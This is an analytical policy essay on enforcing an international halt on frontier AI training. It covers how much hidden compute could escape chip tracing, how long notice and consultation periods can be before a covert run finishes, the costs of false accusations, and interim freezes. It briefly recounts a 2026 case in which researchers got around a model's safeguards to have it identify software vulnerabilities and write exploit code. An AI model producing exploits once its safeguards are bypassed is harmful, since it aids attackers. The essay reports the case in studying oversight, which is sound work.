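The AI Futures Project has made the most specific estimates of how much computing power could escape a halt. It thinks the United States and China could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is because most chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and governments would find the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

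The median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project would have about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) quotes the 80% range as 0.1% to 1.4%. These figures assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out Plan A well. They cover only what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

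Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 0.5% would be about 100,000 chips today, with an 80% range of 20,000 to 280,000. That range overlaps with the upper half of their own range for sites that could stay hidden. The absolute numbers in Plan A are much larger because the scenario takes place around 2030, after years of construction. The project's median at that point is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the chips later.

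A project that diverted 100,000 chips a year at an even pace would divert about 8,000 in 30 days and 1,400 in five days. A notice period therefore adds little to a year of preparation, and it would add even less once monitors were in place.

I doubt that governments could reach 98.5% quickly, for two other reasons. First, Epoch could trace only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Epoch used public information, and governments with subpoenas and inspectors would certainly do better. Scher and colleagues propose giving them several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies, along with electricity data. Second, a sales record shows only the buyer the seller knew about. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips already make up 3% of the world's computing power, twice the 1.5% that Plan A expects to remain untraced.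 Governments would have to follow many of those chips through dealers who had good reason not to keep records.

A small hidden share wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. In a discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the project says a secret effort would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. He gives it around a 10% chance of building an AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Another member puts the overall risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at about 20%.

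One commenter disputes this reasoning because Plan A makes nearly all AI research public, and asks why a secret project that could read it would need more than ten years to cover ground that open developers would have covered in one. The Plan A project replies that computing power drives most progress and that a secret effort would have very little of it. Another commenter objects that a hidden team could rediscover methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. The Plan A project's answer depends on how much progress comes from ideas and how much from chips, which nobody has measured well. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says that its team members had different intuitions.

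Others doubt that governments would act on what they found. Plan A deters cheating by letting each country destroy the other's data centres, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* lists quick and reliable detection of violations as the first challenge in making that threat work. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that radar can show unmistakably that missiles are in the air, while evidence of forbidden AI work would probably need interpretation by experts who disagree. It also criticises Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes before the destruction starts. A consultation period would be one such procedure, so this criticism partly supports having one.

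In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that being able to trace chips doesn't mean governments will agree to it. He notes that the plan's own contributors give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening and, if it did happen, about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years.

### What has to be ready before the accusation

The table gives rough times for a developer with the 20,000-chip cluster in the invented case. The times for copying and new construction follow from the figures above, and the rest are judgments.

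| Action | Starting on the day of notice | With secret preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights to another site | Minutes to hours | Already done |
| Truck the chips to a warehouse | Days | Days |
| Restart the run in one new building | Four months or more | Weeks |
| Continue the run across many small sites | Many months | Days to weeks |
| Acquire as many new chips secretly | Many months | Perhaps weeks, through existing smugglers |

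Five-day and 60-day notice periods both allow the first two of these, and copying is possible even with no notice. Shortening the wait from 60 days to five helps mainly against a developer with a prepared building or network, which might have just enough time in 60 days to move its chips and finish the run there. The extra 55 days do little to help an unprepared developer hide, though it may still use them to finish its run where it is.

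The accuser can't easily tell which kind of developer it faces. A spare data centre with power and cooling but no chips looks like an ordinary commercial project waiting for its chips, and it would be legal under most agreements. But its owner would need to explain why it was empty, and that gets harder as the months pass, because an empty data centre costs a lot and earns nothing.

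## How long a notice period could be, and what could replace it

An accuser that wants to stop a training run has to complete its whole response before the run ends. It must detect the breach, give notice and wait for an answer, consult, decide whether a breach has occurred, and make a measure take effect. If these steps take D, N, K, J and A days, and B is the shortest plausible breakout time, the sizing rule is

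D + N + K + J + A < B.

Two example treaties show what the rule allows. Both examples use the 90-day run from the invented case, where the accuser sent its notice on day 50 and its measure needed ten days to work, and both allow three days for the determination. The first treaty gives the accused five days to answer, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, and then seven days for talks. The second requires three months' notice, as the Vienna Convention does for suspending a treaty, and the parties talk during that time.

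| Step | Deadlines in days | Three months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50 | 50 |
| Notice | 5 | 90 |
| Consultation | 7 | Included above |
| Decision | 3 | 3 |
| Measure takes effect | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 153 |
| Result with a 90-day breakout | Passes by 15 days | Fails by 63 days |
| Result with a 45-day breakout | Fails by 30 days | Fails by 108 days |

A three-month notice period is too long to stop the 90-day run before it finishes, even if the accuser detects the run on its first day, because the steps after detection take 103 days.

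Halving the breakout time makes the first treaty fail too, because the other steps would take 63 days even without any notice or consultation, which is too long. For the treaty to work, the accuser would have to detect the run within 20 days, which would also leave enough time for the same 12 days of waiting.

The next table gives the longest possible notice and consultation periods combined, in days, if the decision and the measure take 13 days.

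| Detection delay | 25-day breakout | 45-day breakout | 90-day breakout | 180-day breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 7 | 27 | 72 | 162 |
| 15 days | None | 17 | 62 | 152 |
| 30 days | None | 2 | 47 | 137 |
| 50 days | None | None | 27 | 117 |

Colossus 2 could train a model of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 25 days, so the first column is plausible. A three-month notice period fits only in the last column.

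Negotiators would have trouble agreeing on the breakout time, B. A developer with a nearly finished model might need only a few more days of training, which is too short for any useful notice period. Negotiators would have to accept some risk, for instance by setting B at a length they expect 95% of breaches to exceed. They can't use averages for the other steps either. If each of the five steps has an independent 10% chance of overrunning, there is a 41% chance that at least one will, so 15 spare days is a thin margin.

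Some of the steps can overlap. If the accuser prepares its measure while it waits for an answer, and then needs two days instead of ten, the treaty can allow eight more days for talks without reducing safety.

An accuser that only wants release from the halt should compare the total time the steps take with the catch-up time. In the invented case, the catch-up time was nine months, or about 270 days, and restarting took 30 days. With three months' notice, the steps take 173 days, which is less than the catch-up time. They would take too long if the catch-up time halved to 135 days, which is roughly what two years of compute growth does to it in Gan's main case.

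### Why four months may suit a state that is leaving

Finke's four-month notice period applies to withdrawal and comes from a similar comparison. A member that wants to stay ahead of an outsider must be free to train by the time the outsider finishes a large data centre. Building one takes at least about four months. In Finke's scenario, the outsider was well behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit, so finishing the data centre would bring it roughly level with the leading members.

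The figure has some slack because the outsider must also train its model. If a member notices the construction after one month and immediately gives notice, the member is free to train in month five, when the outsider is one month into a run of three or four months. The slack would shrink if data centres became quicker to build, which Finke considers possible. Finke also assumes that members can't reliably prevent or predict the outsider's growth. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

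An accused party that is already racing already has its data centre, so an accuser can't count on four months of construction to delay it. If the accuser had to give four months' notice before responding, the steps in the first illustration would take 183 days, about twice as long as the run. Finke's proposal protects a member that wants to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider, but it doesn't cover how long an accuser should wait while a member cheats.

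### What a mistaken accusation costs

A wait that satisfies the sizing rule may still be a bad idea, and one that breaks it may still be better than acting on a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the accusation is true, q the added chance that waiting lets the breach succeed, H the harm from a successful breach, and C the cost of acting against an innocent party. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected cost of pqH. Acting at once is therefore better when

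p·q·H > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently p > C/(C + qH).

The second form shows how certain an accuser must be before it skips the wait. The table sets q to the chance, calculated earlier, that a 90-day run finishes during the notice period: 6% for a 5-day notice period, 33% for 30 days and 100% for 90 days.

| Harm of a successful breach | Certainty needed to skip 5 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
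| Equal to the cost of wrongful action | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 times that cost | 63% | 23% | 9% |
| 100 times that cost | 14% | 3% | 1% |

In the earlier example of 100 monitored sites, an alarm was right about 15% of the time. If a successful breach is ten times as bad as a wrongful strike, an accuser with such an alarm should wait 5 or even 30 days, but not 90. If the breach is a hundred times as bad, striking at once is slightly better than waiting 5 days.

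A wrongful strike could destroy the agreement and start a race that ends in human extinction, so even if a breach could also cause extinction, the accuser should not always strike at once. If a wrongful strike leads to extinction with probability r, C is at least rH, and the certainty needed is at least r/(r + q). With r at 10%, an accuser needs at least 63% certainty to skip a five-day wait, however large H is.

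In practice, consultation produces evidence that changes p, the probability that the alarm is right, whereas the formula assumes that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose an honest operator can show inspectors convincing logs within five days 80% of the time, and a cheating operator can fake them 10% of the time. An alarm that was 15% likely to be right becomes about 2% likely if the operator produces the logs and about 45% likely if it doesn't.

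Suppose again that a successful breach is ten times as bad as a wrongful strike, and also that strikes always work and unstopped breaches always succeed. Striking at once then has an expected harm of 0.85C. Waiting five days and striking only if the logs don't appear lowers that to about 0.4C. Striking honest operators who kept poor records accounts for 0.17C, cheats who avoid a strike by forging logs for 0.15C, and runs that finish during the wait for 0.08C. Better record-keeping would therefore reduce the expected harm more than a shorter deadline would.

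The accuser can also gather evidence before it tells the accused anything. If a second instrument with the same error rates also flags the site, the probability rises from 15% to 77%. This holds only if the two instruments err independently, but a surge in customer demand would raise both a site's heat and its power use.

### Acting first and hearing the accused afterwards

European courts have used cases about frozen assets to work out when a government may act without warning. In October 2001 a United Nations committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets without hearing him. In its 2008 Kadi judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted the lack of warning, because a freeze has to surprise its target to work. But the EU had to give Kadi its reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, hear his answer and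 let a court review the case. The Court annulled the freeze against him because the EU had never told him what the evidence was.

The Court left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU sent Kadi a summary of reasons and froze his assets again. In 2013 the Court confirmed that this second freeze was also unlawful, because none of the allegations justified it. The UN had already removed him from its list in 2012, eleven years after adding him.

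The Court also limited the exception for surprise in a 2011 case about the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group. It held that authorities may skip the hearing only for the first freeze and must hear the target before renewing it. An AI agreement could likewise let a short-term measure begin without warning but have it lapse unless the accused gets a hearing.

Acting first and holding a hearing afterward suits measures that the accuser can reverse. Kadi's frozen money stayed in his accounts and could be released, but a hearing can't repair sabotaged chips. This approach also needs a court that both sides obey. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be a poor substitute because the accused may hold a veto. Even with independent courts, Kadi waited years.

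The US government imposed immediate restrictions in a dispute over two AI models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Lawfare, a site on national security law, explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and avoids the usual public consultation on new rules.

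The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. With a few days' notice, it might have found a narrower way to comply.

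The discussion took place afterwards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

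Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed. General access to Fable returned on 1 July.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that the order was a mistake. If its tests are right, the accusation was true only in that the bypass worked, and leaving the models online for another few days would have done almost no harm. The order did lead Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

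The cost of the order is harder to measure. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the low end of Anthropic's likely valuation 90 days ahead at about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it, with the median near $1.1 trillion. These are forecasts, so they don't show whether Anthropic lost value. Fortune (2026) suggests that OpenAI might also hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order.

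The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. Commerce also cited a provision for "interim controls" on emerging technology. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June.

The June order is only partly comparable to enforcing a halt, because it restricted access to finished models and left training alone. It also involved a government and a company subject to that government's laws, and the company could fix the reported fault, which helps explain why the dispute took 18 days and not years. A rival government can't send the accused developer such an order, so the quickest response to an accusation may be to persuade the developer's own government to act.

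### Freezing the disputed activity during the talks

An interim freeze is a gentler way of acting first. It lowers q, because the run makes no progress during the talks, and it costs an innocent party much less than sabotage. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 20,000 chips idle costs almost $1 million a day, or about $14 million for the 15 days of notice, consultation and decision in the first illustration, while replacing the chips would cost hundreds of millions.

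Suppose a freeze does 3% as much harm as wrongly destroying the site, and a successful breach is ten times as bad as that destruction. A 90-day run has a 17% chance of finishing in a given 15-day period, so a freeze is worthwhile once the chance that the suspicion is correct exceeds about 2%. An alarm that is right 15% of the time would easily justify a freeze, but it would not justify striking immediately instead of waiting five days.

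Stopping the machines can be almost instant. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's controls on unreleased models. Its system stops the model output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A developer can also save a training run and later resume it near where it stopped. But OpenAI built this system to control its own models, and the system gives no foreign government the power to use it. Under a treaty, the slow part would be getting someone with that power to give the order.

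The scope of the freeze affects both how much an honest owner loses and how others can verify it. If the whole building shuts down, its heat and power use fall, which satellites or a power meter can confirm, but an honest owner loses all its customers during the freeze. If only large training runs are frozen, an honest owner loses very little, because the halt already bans them. But a cheat would claim its chips were serving customers, and outsiders can't easily tell that apart from training.

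Inspectors with access to a company's internal records could see which jobs use the most compute and whether a frozen one had restarted. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose placing American and Chinese inspectors in each other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres, and could read but not change internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. AI companies already collect most of these records for themselves.

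The usual objection to inspection is that no government would expose its companies' trade secrets to a rival. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal these secrets through bribed employees and hacking, so inspection would change little. That reply is weaker for military work on the same chips, and a company may still prefer some risk of theft to certain disclosure. Inspectors would also have to be in place before the accusation, because negotiating access afterward could take longer than the training run.

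Inspectors in known companies can't verify a freeze at a site nobody has declared, so a freeze order works best at known sites.

If the parties can't agree on a freeze, they could require the accused developer to report certain actions in advance, such as every chip transfer and every large new computing job. This requirement is light enough to impose on weak evidence, but it would not stop a training run already under way.

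### How rivals could abuse a freeze

A low threshold for freezes invites false accusations, though accidental ones would be tolerable. If monitors check every site monthly, 5% of honest sites set off an alarm each time, and each alarm leads to a 15-day freeze, honest sites would lose about 2.5% of their working time on average.

A malicious accuser could do much more damage. Scher and colleagues set a limit of twenty challenge inspections a year. If a treaty allowed the same number of 15-day freezes, a rival could use them all on one country's most important data centre and keep it shut for 300 days. Limiting the number of freezes per site, and requiring new evidence for a second one, would prevent this.

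The treaty could also make the accuser pay for the idle time if the accusation proves baseless. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a mild version of this, under which its council considers whether a state that abused a challenge inspection should bear some of the cost. Payment would discourage a company more than a government, since a state that wanted to slow its rival might be willing to pay $14 million.

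The June order shows that an accusation can come from a business rival without being dishonest. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, led to the order. Amazon develops its own AI models, but it had also invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, Fortune reports. It stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, which makes sabotage an unlikely motive. A competitor without such a stake could send the same kind of report and profit from the result. Whoever orders a freeze should therefore see the evidence and test it, even if only for a few hours. Anthropic says that by 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence.

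### Deadlines that depend on the danger

An agreement doesn't need a single notice period for every kind of breach. A graded scheme might look like this.

| Suspected breach | Time to answer | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete chip records | 30 days | The owner registers chip transfers in advance |
| Unexplained power use at a declared site | 5 days | Large training jobs stop |
| Evidence of a run far above the limit | 24 hours | All the suspected chips stop |

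One objection is that the accuser will call everything an emergency. Governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypassed safeguard, as Anthropic noted after the June order. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a bypass on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Companies would respond according to the score. Because the companies are grading faults in their own products, governments may want their own scale.

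A treaty could reduce such arguments by grading breaches on something measurable, such as the number of chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes four months on 10,000 H100s and 12 days on 100,000, so a five-day answering period would take up 4% of the first run and over 40% of the second. An accuser could estimate the number of chips from a site's power use before sending its notice, but that estimate wouldn't show how much of the run is already complete.

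Deadlines could also shorten automatically as compute grows. Gan concludes that a long pause needs additional safeguards, an earlier scheduled restart or a response standard that changes with time. But a notice period would have to shrink much faster than compute grows. In the first illustration, detection, decision and action take 63 days of the 90-day run, which leaves 27 for waiting. If sites become 10% faster, the same run takes 82 days and leaves 19, so the permitted wait falls by 30%.

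No days would remain if the run took 63 days, which would require 43% more capacity. Capacity at the largest site has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate a 43% increase would take less than four months. An automatic formula would soon leave the accused no time to answer unless detection improved or the agreement limited growth. It would also give an honest country with fast-growing data centres less protection every month.

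### Making the breakout slower or the response faster

Lower limits on compute would help by slowing the run. If the accuser detects the run on day 50, the steps with three months' notice end on day 153. The run in the invented case would last slightly longer than that if the developer could connect only 11,700 chips instead of 20,000. The accuser might take longer to notice the smaller site, which would offset some of the gain.

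The gain also shrinks over time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, the run would take 51 days after one year, and the limit would have to fall to 3,900 chips to restore the original margin. Finke points out that a compute limit doesn't stop AI progress, because data and algorithms keep improving. The threshold for banned runs in the draft by Scher and colleagues is already low enough to forbid a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Lower limits would prevent more work that is useful and harmless. The proposal to keep dangerous AI two to three years away would face the same trade-off on a larger scale.

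Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, instead lets both countries keep adding chips but puts new data centres where the rival could seize them. The United States would build its new sites in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither owner could defend its sites, but each could destroy its chips before the rival captured them. Both countries would then fall back on smaller reserves of chips, agreed in advance and roughly in proportion to their strength before the deal.

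The reasoning is that more distant sites would be more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. The two countries might fight over them, one might seize and hold them, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble and race with far more compute than before.

The location would also make it harder to disperse the chips. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so the United States couldn't bring its chips home without crossing the territory or airspace of one of them. An accused American developer would therefore have little chance to move its hardware after a warning. The developer could still copy the model weights elsewhere if the site's network connections were fast enough.

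The proposal has serious weaknesses. It covers only new data centres, so the chips already in the United States and China would remain hard to reach unless the two countries moved them, though they would matter less if the new data centres held far more chips. Canada and Mongolia would have to accept becoming targets. If each country can destroy the other's chips within hours, a government that expects an attack has reason to strike first, a problem Powell describes in his account of surprise attacks.

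A faster response also leaves more time for talks. If destroying the site takes hours instead of ten days, the first illustration allows almost 37 days of notice and consultation instead of 27. Each country would need a guarantee that its rival would use those days for talks, since nobody could undo the destruction if the alarm were false.
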